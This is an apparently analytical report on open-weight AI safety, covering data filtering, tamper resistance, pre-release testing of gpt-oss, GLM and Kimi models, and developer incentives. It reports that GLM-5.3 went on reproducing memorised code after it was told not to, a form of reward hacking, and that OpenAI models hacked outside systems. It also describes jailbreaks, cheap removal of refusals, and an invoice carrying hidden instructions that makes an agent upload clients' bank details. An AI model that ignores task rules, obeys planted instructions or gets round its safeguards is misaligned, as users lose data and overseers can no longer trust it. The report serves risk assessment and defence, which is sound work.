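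Licences can also become looser when people modify a model. In 15% of cases, a derivative had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the same terms, but derivatives that changed licence most often switched to one without such limits. Developers may still be adding more rules, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that downloads were shifting towards models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy.

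### Filtering the training data

The most promising approach to lasting protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for words from a list based on scientific papers about the subject. About 92% of documents pass. A small language model can then examine the flagged documents and decide which to remove, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. For most of the training data, the researchers skipped this second stage and removed everything the word list caught (8.4% of documents). This made the filter stricter but also removed many harmless documents.

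The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology, and no worse than the others on subjects outside biology. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights), more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training protections but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

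Ten thousand steps of training is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, and perhaps about $50, if the attacker already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this text is the main obstacle. The dataset they used, along with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and it was only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

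The value of filtering therefore depends on how hard the missing data is to get. Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where it is easy, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The largest models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but not in other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences, which come from a public database, restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. The cost increased with model size, so much larger models may cost more to retrain.

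*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that filtering is uniquely durable because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. This is true, but the protein results show that for about the price of a restaurant meal, someone can sometimes teach the model that capability.

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary. An agent with a search tool could find such material, but the researchers point out that a person could too, so the model may add little when the answer is easy to look up. A model could add more by combining several sources or explaining a failed experiment. The questions did not test either ability.

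The biology test was also multiple choice, and the models were not trained to act as chatbots or agents. The results show that filtering can remove factual knowledge from a fairly small model, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop a frontier model from helping with laboratory work.

Filtering pretraining data is probably less suited to cyber capabilities. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can limit harmful abilities closely tied to useful ones, as attacking software is to defending it. GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, so removing hacking articles from its pretraining data would not have prevented them. Filtering also works poorly against toxic language, possibly because producing it doesn't depend on precise facts.

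### Making the missing knowledge harder to restore

Filtering leaves a model ignorant but still able to learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also make unwanted knowledge harder to learn later. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the model's error L at predicting text. Now and then, they add a step that increases its error on unwanted text:

- Ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(text to keep)
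- Suppression step: θ ← θ + η∇L(unwanted text)

Here η is the size of the step, and ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest. Glarou and Jaggi used medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Undoing this method on a 1-billion-parameter model took over 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. If the same factor applied to O'Brien and colleagues' model, an attacker would spend roughly $1,000 to $2,000 on computing instead of $50 to $100. That would not stop an organised group, but finding 20 times as much suitable text might be difficult.

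Filtering and suppression are most useful against people who can run a model but cannot retrain it, or who lack the right data. They also work against hobbyists who remove refusals and share the results, because removing a refusal does not restore missing knowledge. They do not stop a group that has both the data and someone who can train models.

Removing sensitive knowledge makes a model less useful to legitimate specialists, such as vaccine researchers who need virology. They can give the model papers to read, but that is less convenient than using a model that already knows the field. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could restore the removed knowledge fairly efficiently, while an attacker would need substantial resources to do so. The developer could then publish the filtered model and offer a fuller version to approved users. Another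 technique confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release.

### Training refusals to resist removal

Developers can also try to protect a model after pretraining. Some methods simulate tampering during safety training and reward the model for remaining safe. Others, such as circuit breaking, scramble the model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

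Researchers who propose these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams test the methods, even the best fail after several hundred steps, and many fail after a few dozen. The five specially trained models in TamperBench had this problem too. Each method prepares a model for a narrow range of attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing the settings until something works.

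This kind of training may stop someone who gives up after one standard attempt, but not someone willing to make 40. The methods that hold up best against fine-tuning tend to make the model less knowledgeable and fluent for every user.

Circuit breaking helps with one weakness of filtering. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, it stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied that information.

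Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel think it is too early to dismiss tamper resistance, and they may be right because the field is young. Casper and colleagues are less sure that any method can make tampering difficult enough to matter, since thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They list tamper resistance among 16 unsolved problems in open-model safety. Others include testing thousands of derivatives and tracing a modified model back to its original, which could help investigators but would not stop an attacker.

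### Adding a separate classifier

In August 2026, the French AI company Mistral released an open classifier with 3 billion parameters, which checks what goes into or comes out of a larger model and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains that most classifiers have fixed categories of harm, while this one takes a plain-language question, such as whether a text promotes violence. It then calculates a score from the strength of its "yes" and "no" answers, z_yes and z_no:

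score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

A score near 1 means the answer is almost certainly yes. The deployer chooses the score at which the system blocks something. A security company could allow exploit code that a mental-health service would block, without retraining the classifier. Mistral reports that in its own tests, Shieldstral matches open classifiers up to seven times its size.

A company that runs Shieldstral can use it to block misuse by its customers. It does not stop an attacker with a private copy of the main model, who has no reason to install it. It could be more useful to hosting companies, which run the largest models for most users. Running it takes some extra computing, and honest users face a short delay and the occasional wrongly blocked request.

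### Whether removable safeguards are worth having

Training a model to refuse may still be worthwhile even if anyone can remove the refusals for a few dollars. The usual argument is that refusals still stop people who are curious, impulsive or unwilling to make much effort. Researchers have not measured how many people give up after a refusal, but there is some indirect evidence that small obstacles matter.

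10a Labs counted about 30 new applications a month that used uncensored models in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began months before the automated removal tool came out and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Models that were already available seem to have attracted many more users once they became easy to install. The timing could be a coincidence, and most of these developers were not trying to hurt anyone, but inconvenience probably also deters people with casual bad intentions.

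Limited hosting is another obstacle to using uncensored models. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models available through OpenRouter. Someone who wants a large uncensored model may therefore have to rent servers and set the model up themselves, although at least one company sells access to uncensored models directly.

These obstacles no longer matter once someone else has overcome them. One skilled person can strip the refusals from a model and share the result, and everyone else then only has to find that copy. The original developer's refusals then mainly stop people who don't know such copies exist or don't care enough to look for one. Knowledge missing from a model is somewhat harder to restore and share, because someone has to find dangerous training data first and then be willing to publish the result.

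## What developers test and publish before release

Anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, so a developer has to test the model without them to know what it is about to publish. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025 and published the results. Z.ai has reported no such test for GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, although both are much better at hacking than gpt-oss. It did delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks on safety grounds, which was unusual for a Chinese developer.

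### Safety frameworks and the attackers they assume

After the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, many AI companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe harms and what they will do about the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these frameworks as layers of if-then commitments, in which a company applies safeguards it chose in advance if a model crosses a capability threshold. The company might restrict a model to verified users if it crosses a low threshold, or withhold it from public release if it crosses a high one, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Nearly all the published frameworks have thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody knows yet whether companies would keep these commitments under pressure.

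Companies mostly use three kinds of test to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. In automated tests, the model attempts a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from it. In uplift trials, researchers compare what people can do with and without the model.

Zhang says that developers often don't specify which attacker a test represents, and proposes describing the attacker in advance by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If a tester types in dangerous questions and counts the refusals, the result applies to someone with little skill or patience, but not to a funded team that could train the model further. This matters a good deal for open models, because the developer can't add safeguards to downloaded copies if the test turns out to have been too narrow.

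Harder tests can still leave developers unsure how dangerous a model is. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model but kept the weights private.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible through fine-tuning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They object that other developers had estimated the harm from open releases from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would use a modified version.

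OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can add a lot of post-training. OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning system as for its own reasoning models, so few real attackers could have done better.

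OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on them fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests such as difficult science questions. OpenAI then trained it separately for biology and for hacking.

For biology, OpenAI improved gpt-oss's use of a web browser and trained it on a mixture of public and internal biology data. A novice probably lacks the expertise to put some of that data together, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what a novice could get from the model than to a typical case.

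The researchers then gave the model four biology tests, which covered unwritten laboratory know-how, mistakes in written procedures, failed experiments, and long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts. Testing only the released version would therefore not have shown what the model knew. However, the fine-tuned model scored below the experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

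OpenAI had to decide what these scores meant for release. Its Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. It had placed o3, another closed model, below that level and used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests as the main comparison for gpt-oss.

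The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on laboratory know-how and lower on the other three biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On these, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

The comparison with other open models was closer. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on laboratory know-how and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on written procedures. On the long-form questions, there was no clear difference between it and Kimi K2, R1-0528 or Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It was clearly better than all three at diagnosing failed experiments, probably the most worrying of the four skills because a novice in a laboratory is likely to need it often.

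OpenAI did not give the rival models the hostile training or tools it gave gpt-oss. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, which is an error on the side of caution. The larger weakness is that the comparison depends on what other companies had already published. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had kept their weights private, gpt-oss would have been a big step for open models with the same scores.

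For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag problems from school and university competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. It also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The fine-tuned model again scored below o3, and OpenAI considered o3 well below High for hacking.

Wallace and colleagues point out that success on such exercises would not prove a model dangerous, but that failure is a strong sign that it lacks skills needed for a real attack. That inference was reasonable for a weak model in 2025 but would be less reassuring now. OpenAI also looked briefly at building better software around gpt-oss for hacking and found that it helped very little, but NSFOCUS later got a different result with GLM-5.2. A developer repeating OpenAI's exercise today would need to put much more effort into that software.

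OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Disappointingly, with refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. O'Brien and colleagues got a much stronger effect by removing nearly all text related to biological threats, so halving the data on a subject is probably not enough.

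OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights. OpenAI did not publish the fine-tuned versions and described its methods only in general terms.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and had a commercial reason to release the model, so this was far from an independent review. But OpenAI stated which attacker it had in mind, published results that outsiders could challenge and tested something close to what people could make from the download. A small developer could not easily afford the millions of dollars of computing that this took. Removing only the refusals costs very little, though, and would have been enough to turn that zero into a meaningful score.

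### Z.ai's two releases

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published coding scores but, according to CAISI, no results for cyber capability, safeguards or resistance to attacks on agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and did not answer TechCrunch's questions. CAISI finished its own assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the weights came out, so it could inform users but not affect the release.

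Z.ai, by contrast, said it would use the two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights to test and strengthen the safeguards. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai reserved the model's more sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Z.ai had also trained the model to reject malicious requests while still helping with legitimate security tests. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

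The partners included researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security groups such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai also opened a public disclosure ledger listing 2,436 flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel. Axios describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high severity, but ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 as medium to high, a much lower threshold.

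The ledger and Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects for bugs are both useful to the people who maintain this software. But the ledger is ambiguous evidence about safety. The 2,436 flaws it lists show how well GLM models can find weaknesses, which is the reason to worry about the weights. The ledger doesn't show how GLM-5.3 responds to someone who wants to attack a system, or what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning.

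Z.ai gave its partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing the weights, but the restrictions then ended for everyone who downloaded the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for the models best at writing exploits and have no date for lifting that rule.

The delay also did not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and faster version of the model, whose weights Z.ai published on the day of the announcement. A weaker model may well need less caution, but judging that requires comparing the two models after someone has removed their refusals and trained them further. Z.ai has published no such results for either model.

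### Outside tests of the GLM safeguards

Whether GLM-5.2 refuses depends heavily on how someone asks. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in its answers.

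CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench and counted how many messages it exchanged before refusing, up to a limit of 300. It never refused. The tasks did not mention a crime, and a security tester might make the same request. A model trained to recognise bad intentions from the wording of a question has little evidence of them when it receives a vulnerable program and a technical goal.

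GLM-5.2 was more cautious on sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but not more cautious than the US models. Publicly available jailbreaks again tended to make its answers less detailed.

CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it reads. None of the 31 public attacks it tried succeeded. CAISI then had an automated system search for attacks suited to each model, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the closed US ones. Resistance to hijacking helps a company that uses GLM-5.2 as an office assistant, but it doesn't protect anyone from a person who deliberately gives the agent a harmful task.

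The US models in these safeguard tests had their server-side filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals built into its weights. The comparison fairly reflects what users of each model get, but it doesn't show whose refusal training is better. CAISI also tested only prompting and did not remove any refusals, so a determined person could get at least as much from GLM-5.2 as the results show.

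SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses most malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's dual-use tasks, which also have legitimate purposes, resembled CAISI's exploit exercises more than its openly malicious questions. If so, both groups found that GLM-5.2 refuses people who state a criminal purpose but helps those who only describe the task. The refusals would then stop some careless amateurs but hardly anyone who knows how to set up an agent.

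A model that refuses nearly every task in a cyber benchmark, as Opus 4.7 does, will also refuse many defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its breach. Neither Anthropic nor Z.ai has found a good way to tell defenders from attackers by the text of a request, which is the main argument for vetting users instead.

Z.ai's extra two weeks of work on GLM-5.3 did not noticeably change this pattern. Irregular used the officially released weights for its 13 simulated attacks and recorded no refusals at all, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out a high refusal rate. If a model refuses each task with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of no refusals in *n* tasks is:

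P(no refusals) = (1 − r)ⁿ

A model that refused half of attack tasks like Irregular's would refuse none of 13 about once in 8,000 tries. A model that refused a fifth of them would refuse none of 13 about 5% of the time. GLM-5.3 might therefore refuse such a task occasionally, but it is very unlikely to refuse a large share of them.

Fasano and colleagues tested how easily people can get past the refusals that GLM-5.3 does give. In their simulated tests, simple methods worked between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards switched on. Even at the 64% rate, refusals give little protection against an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries and a 95% chance in three.

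Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks and the comparison. The comparison also favours Claude, because Anthropic can run filters on its own servers and has probably trained Claude against simple attacks. But the finding about GLM-5.3 is consistent with Irregular's, and anyone with the weights can check it. The claim that Claude resisted every attack covers only the attacks Anthropic tried.

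### When a model has seen the answers

Pogorelec also describes how a model's memory of open-source code can complicate pre-release tests of its dangerous capabilities. Irregular hid new flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the program's original code from memory. Comparing that code with the altered version can reveal the planted flaw. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what the model had already found.

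The model broke no rules by doing this, but its score partly measured memory instead of the ability to find flaws in unfamiliar code. Cutting off the internet doesn't help, because the code is already in the model's weights. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models. Scores that depend on memory can overstate the danger to owners of private software that was not in the model's training data. For widely used open-source software, an attacker would also benefit from the model's memory.

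In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to get the right answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score while breaking the rules of the task. If a developer rewards such answers during training because they are correct, the model may learn to ignore instructions more often. This matters to honest users too, because a company that deploys the model relies on it to stay within limits. Irregular advises companies to check how well the model obeys restrictions before giving it more access.

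### Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral

UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted.

This order was better than GLM-5.2's, because outsiders could see independent results before anyone could download the model. Moonshot then published the weights as planned. An early warning helps only if the developer is willing to act on it, or if defenders can do something useful in four days.

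Evidence about DeepSeek and Alibaba comes largely from other organisations' tests. Wallace and colleagues measured the biology skills of DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking only as a comparison for gpt-oss. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio's tests. An outside group that starts work when the weights appear will usually lag behind releases, particularly when a company releases new models every two months.

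Meta has done more of its own testing. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes uplift trials in which volunteers attempted simulated cyberattacks with and without the model. Having the model did not significantly help them. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. Zhang also lists Meta among the companies that have set capability thresholds for extra safeguards.

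Mistral's most visible recent contribution is its Shieldstral classifier, which does not measure how dangerous a Mistral model would be if someone ran it without the filter.

### What agent developers disclose

An agent framework can change both what a model can do and what it refuses, so testing the model alone is not enough if people will use it inside one. A company that sells an agent needs to test the complete product, even if another developer made the model.

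*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic survey of whether companies do this. It covers 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants with tools, agents that operate a web browser and products that automate office work. The researchers recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent from public documents and asked its developer for corrections.

Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents (83%), and there was no information about outside testing for 23 (77%). Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. These figures measure disclosure, not testing, because a company may test a product and keep the results private, though customers can't act on results they haven't seen.

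The index covers mainly commercial products and includes little about free security frameworks such as HexStrike or Villager, which often come from one person or a small group. Their maintainers rarely have the money for formal tests. They also can't know which model someone will connect, and a user may later switch from a model that refuses half the requests it receives to one that refuses none. A maintainer could still document what the framework lets an agent do and which permissions are on by default.

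### Closed models fail too

Closed developers test more and publish more, but people still get past their safeguards. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone who knew a working jailbreak for one of those models would have had much the same freedom as someone with an open model, at least for a while.

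xAI and Google can block a jailbreak for every user once they learn of it, while Z.ai can block it only on its own service. But attackers have a strong incentive to keep jailbreaks secret, so one could keep working for months in a closed model with poor monitoring.

Since open developers cannot make such repairs everywhere, they should run more demanding tests before release than closed developers do. In practice, closed developers mostly run the more demanding tests, with gpt-oss the main exception among open models.

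### The releases compared

The table covers four open releases with enough public information to compare. "None known" means that no such test or document is publicly known, though the developer may have one internally.

| Question | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested dangerous capabilities before the weights came out? | OpenAI, for biology and cyber | None known | Z.ai and its partners, for cyber | UK AISI and CAISI, for cyber |
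| Did the developer test the model after hostile fine-tuning? | Yes, in both subjects | None known | None known | None known |
| What results were public when the weights came out? | Worst-case results and comparisons with other models | Coding and general scores | Cyber scores and a ledger of flaws found | Joint government assessment |
| Did outsiders test it before the weights came out? | Yes, SecureBio for biology | None known | Yes, selected universities and security firms | Yes, UK AISI and CAISI |
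| Was there a published safety framework? | Yes | No | None known | None known |
| Was the release staged? | Delayed for tests, then open to all | No safety delay | Partners and subscribers first, weights two weeks later | Paid service first, weights 11 days later |

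## Why safety practice differs between developers

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by deliberately making it as dangerous as it could before deciding to publish it, while Z.ai published GLM-5.2 with no results on dangerous capabilities. The best single explanation is that developers bear the costs of testing and delay, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Small budgets, unclear responsibility and weak laws add to the problem. Some developers also believe that openness makes AI safer, which explains why they publish weights but not why they skip tests.

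### Who pays for caution

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes what a laboratory gains from a release as:

U = π − χJ

Here π is the developer's profit, J is the expected harm over time, and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Society bears all of J.

Suppose two more months of testing would cost a developer $20 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm. The tests would be worth doing for society, but if the developer bears only 5% of the harm, testing saves it $10 million, for a net loss of $10 million. The developer would come out ahead only if it bore more than 10% of the harm.

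Open developers probably bear a smaller share of the consequences of misuse than closed ones do. Anthropic's account records can link an attack to Claude, and the company may then be held responsible. Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, and victims will rarely know which model an attacker used.

Caution can also be profitable. Commey points out that keeping a model on the company's servers protects subscription revenue, so a closed company may restrict it more than is good for society. Publishing the weights can be profitable even when it is too risky for everyone else, because it attracts users and makes a competitor's product less valuable. A company's choice to publish or withhold the weights is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks the model is.

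Wealthy companies with closed models face the same temptation to cut corners. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had plenty of money and experienced testers, so a shortage of either doesn't explain why executives would dismiss the warnings.

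### Competition, and what pushes back

Customers can compare prices and coding scores in minutes, but they can't easily tell how carefully a developer tested a model for dangerous biological capabilities. Developers competing for customers therefore have more reason to spend on what customers can see. Z.ai's share price rose sharply after it launched GLM-5.2, although it had published no safety framework for the model.

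Business customers demand some kinds of safety. However, Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says that companies adopt open models for lower costs, privacy and control, and that many do not address the risks. Companies also have most reason to care about risks to themselves, since a company suffers directly if someone hijacks its office assistant but loses little if the same model helps a stranger attack somebody else. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model resisted hijacking better than other open models but never refused to write exploits. These results don't prove that Z.ai prioritized risks to its customers, because resistance to hijacking may be easier to train.

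Reputation seems to have some effect on safety practice. Z.ai went from no safety delay for GLM-5.2 to a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 in about two months. Its budget and China's laws can't have changed much in that time, so neither explains the change well. Outside criticism of GLM-5.2 may have contributed, and so may GLM-5.3's unexpectedly strong hacking skills.

The two-week delay in releasing the weights also cost Z.ai little money. Subscribers could pay to use GLM-5.3 from the first day, and no other hosting company could download the weights and undercut Z.ai during the delay. A longer delay, or a decision to withhold the weights, would better show how much Z.ai would give up for safety.

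Governments put more pressure on closed American developers than on open Chinese ones. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that two weeks after the US order that led Anthropic to switch off its strongest models, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually. US officials can test Z.ai's models and publish the results, but they can't stop Z.ai from releasing them.

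### What testing costs

The table gives rough costs for several kinds of check, taken from work on different models. These costs cover mainly data and computing, not staff time.

| Check | Approximate cost | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing what an agent can access by default | A few hours' work | Everyone, including volunteers |
| Removing a model's refusals before testing it | Under $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model | Any laboratory and some volunteers |
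| Ten runs through AISI's simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 | $460, if someone else supplies the network | Any laboratory |
| Building a specialist biology dataset and tests | Over $200,000 | Large laboratories, or small ones with a partner |
| Worst-case fine-tuning like OpenAI's | Up to millions of dollars | Large laboratories |

A small laboratory cannot match OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss, and spending money on tests leaves it less for catching up with competitors. Volunteers who maintain a framework have even fewer resources. CyberStrikeAI, for example, had only seven code contributors. Volunteer maintainers can document permissions and choose safe defaults, but they cannot test their software with every model that people might connect to it.

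But lack of money doesn't explain why developers skip the cheap checks. Z.ai could easily afford to remove GLM-5.2's refusals and rerun its cyber tests. Small developers can also get help with the expensive checks, as Moonshot did when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3.

Having money doesn't guarantee disclosure either. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, but Özcan and colleagues note that it published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't commit it to publishing one. Resources seem to limit how thorough a developer can be, while incentives determine how close it comes to that limit.

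### One agent and many checkers

Most agents combine parts from several suppliers, and each supplier can reasonably assume that another has checked for danger. Suppose a twelve-person accounting firm wants an agent to process invoices. It rents an open model from a hosting company, runs it in a free framework, and installs three add-ons that read email, look up client records and upload files to online storage.

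An attacker then sends the firm an invoice containing hidden instructions to collect every client's bank details and upload them to the attacker's account. The agent obeys, and each add-on does exactly what its author designed it to do. Before this happened:

- The model's developer had tested whether the model refuses openly malicious requests. It expected anyone building a product to test that product.
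- The hosting company ran the model as published and assumed that the developer had tested it.
- The framework's maintainers had supplied a sandbox and permission settings, and left it to the user to switch them on.
- The authors of the add-ons had each confirmed that their own add-on worked.
- The add-on registry had scanned all three for malicious code and correctly found none.
- The accounting firm saw a well-known model, a popular framework and three add-ons that had passed a scan. Nobody on its staff could have tested them further.

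The danger came from the combination, which nobody had tested. The registry couldn't have tested every combination, because ClawHub had 65,175 listings in June, which makes about 46 trillion possible sets of three before counting the choice of model. The firm had only one set to test, but it knew the least about security. The framework's maintainers could have helped with the least effort, by making the agent ask a person before it sends data to a new destination.

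The problem is worse when the person assembling the agent is the attacker, because every supplier who expects the user to make the final safety check is then relying on someone who wants to cause harm.

Still, split responsibility is only part of the explanation. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Many of the 30 come from companies that control the whole agent and couldn't reasonably assume that someone else had tested it.

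### What hubs and hosting companies require

Model hubs put more effort into checking whether a file is safe to download than whether a model is safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues describe Guardian, a scanner that works with Hugging Face and has found vulnerabilities in thousands of open models. It looks for problems such as hidden backdoors and code that attacks the computer running the model. A copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed could pass this scan, because it doesn't threaten the person who downloads it. Hugging Face also has content rules, but it had flagged fewer than a fifth of the uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*.

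For the riskiest models, Özcan and colleagues propose giving the weights only to researchers whose credentials have been checked, as UK Biobank does with medical data. This would keep out casual users, but a single leak could make the weights available to anyone, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

Hosting companies have more control because they run the model and can see the requests. Commey lists identity checks, rate limits, monitoring, and emergency access for verified defenders among the measures they could use. Each costs money or inconveniences honest customers, who can easily take the same model elsewhere. Nine companies offered GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, almost all at the same price. An attacker needs to find just one that doesn't block misuse properly. If each had an 80% chance of blocking it, independently of the others, the chance that all nine did would be 0.8⁹, or about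 13%.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 does little about this, because it requires a safety review only for the largest hosting companies, which already have reputations to protect. It exempts the small companies that are most likely to be lax.

### What the law requires

The main rules differ in whether they are compulsory, and in which models and developers they cover.

| Rule | Compulsory? | Does it cover open models? | Does it cover foreign developers? |
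|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, with lighter duties for many | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU |
| US vetting framework | No | No | Focuses on leading US developers |
| White House accord | No | No stated exemption | No foreign signatories |
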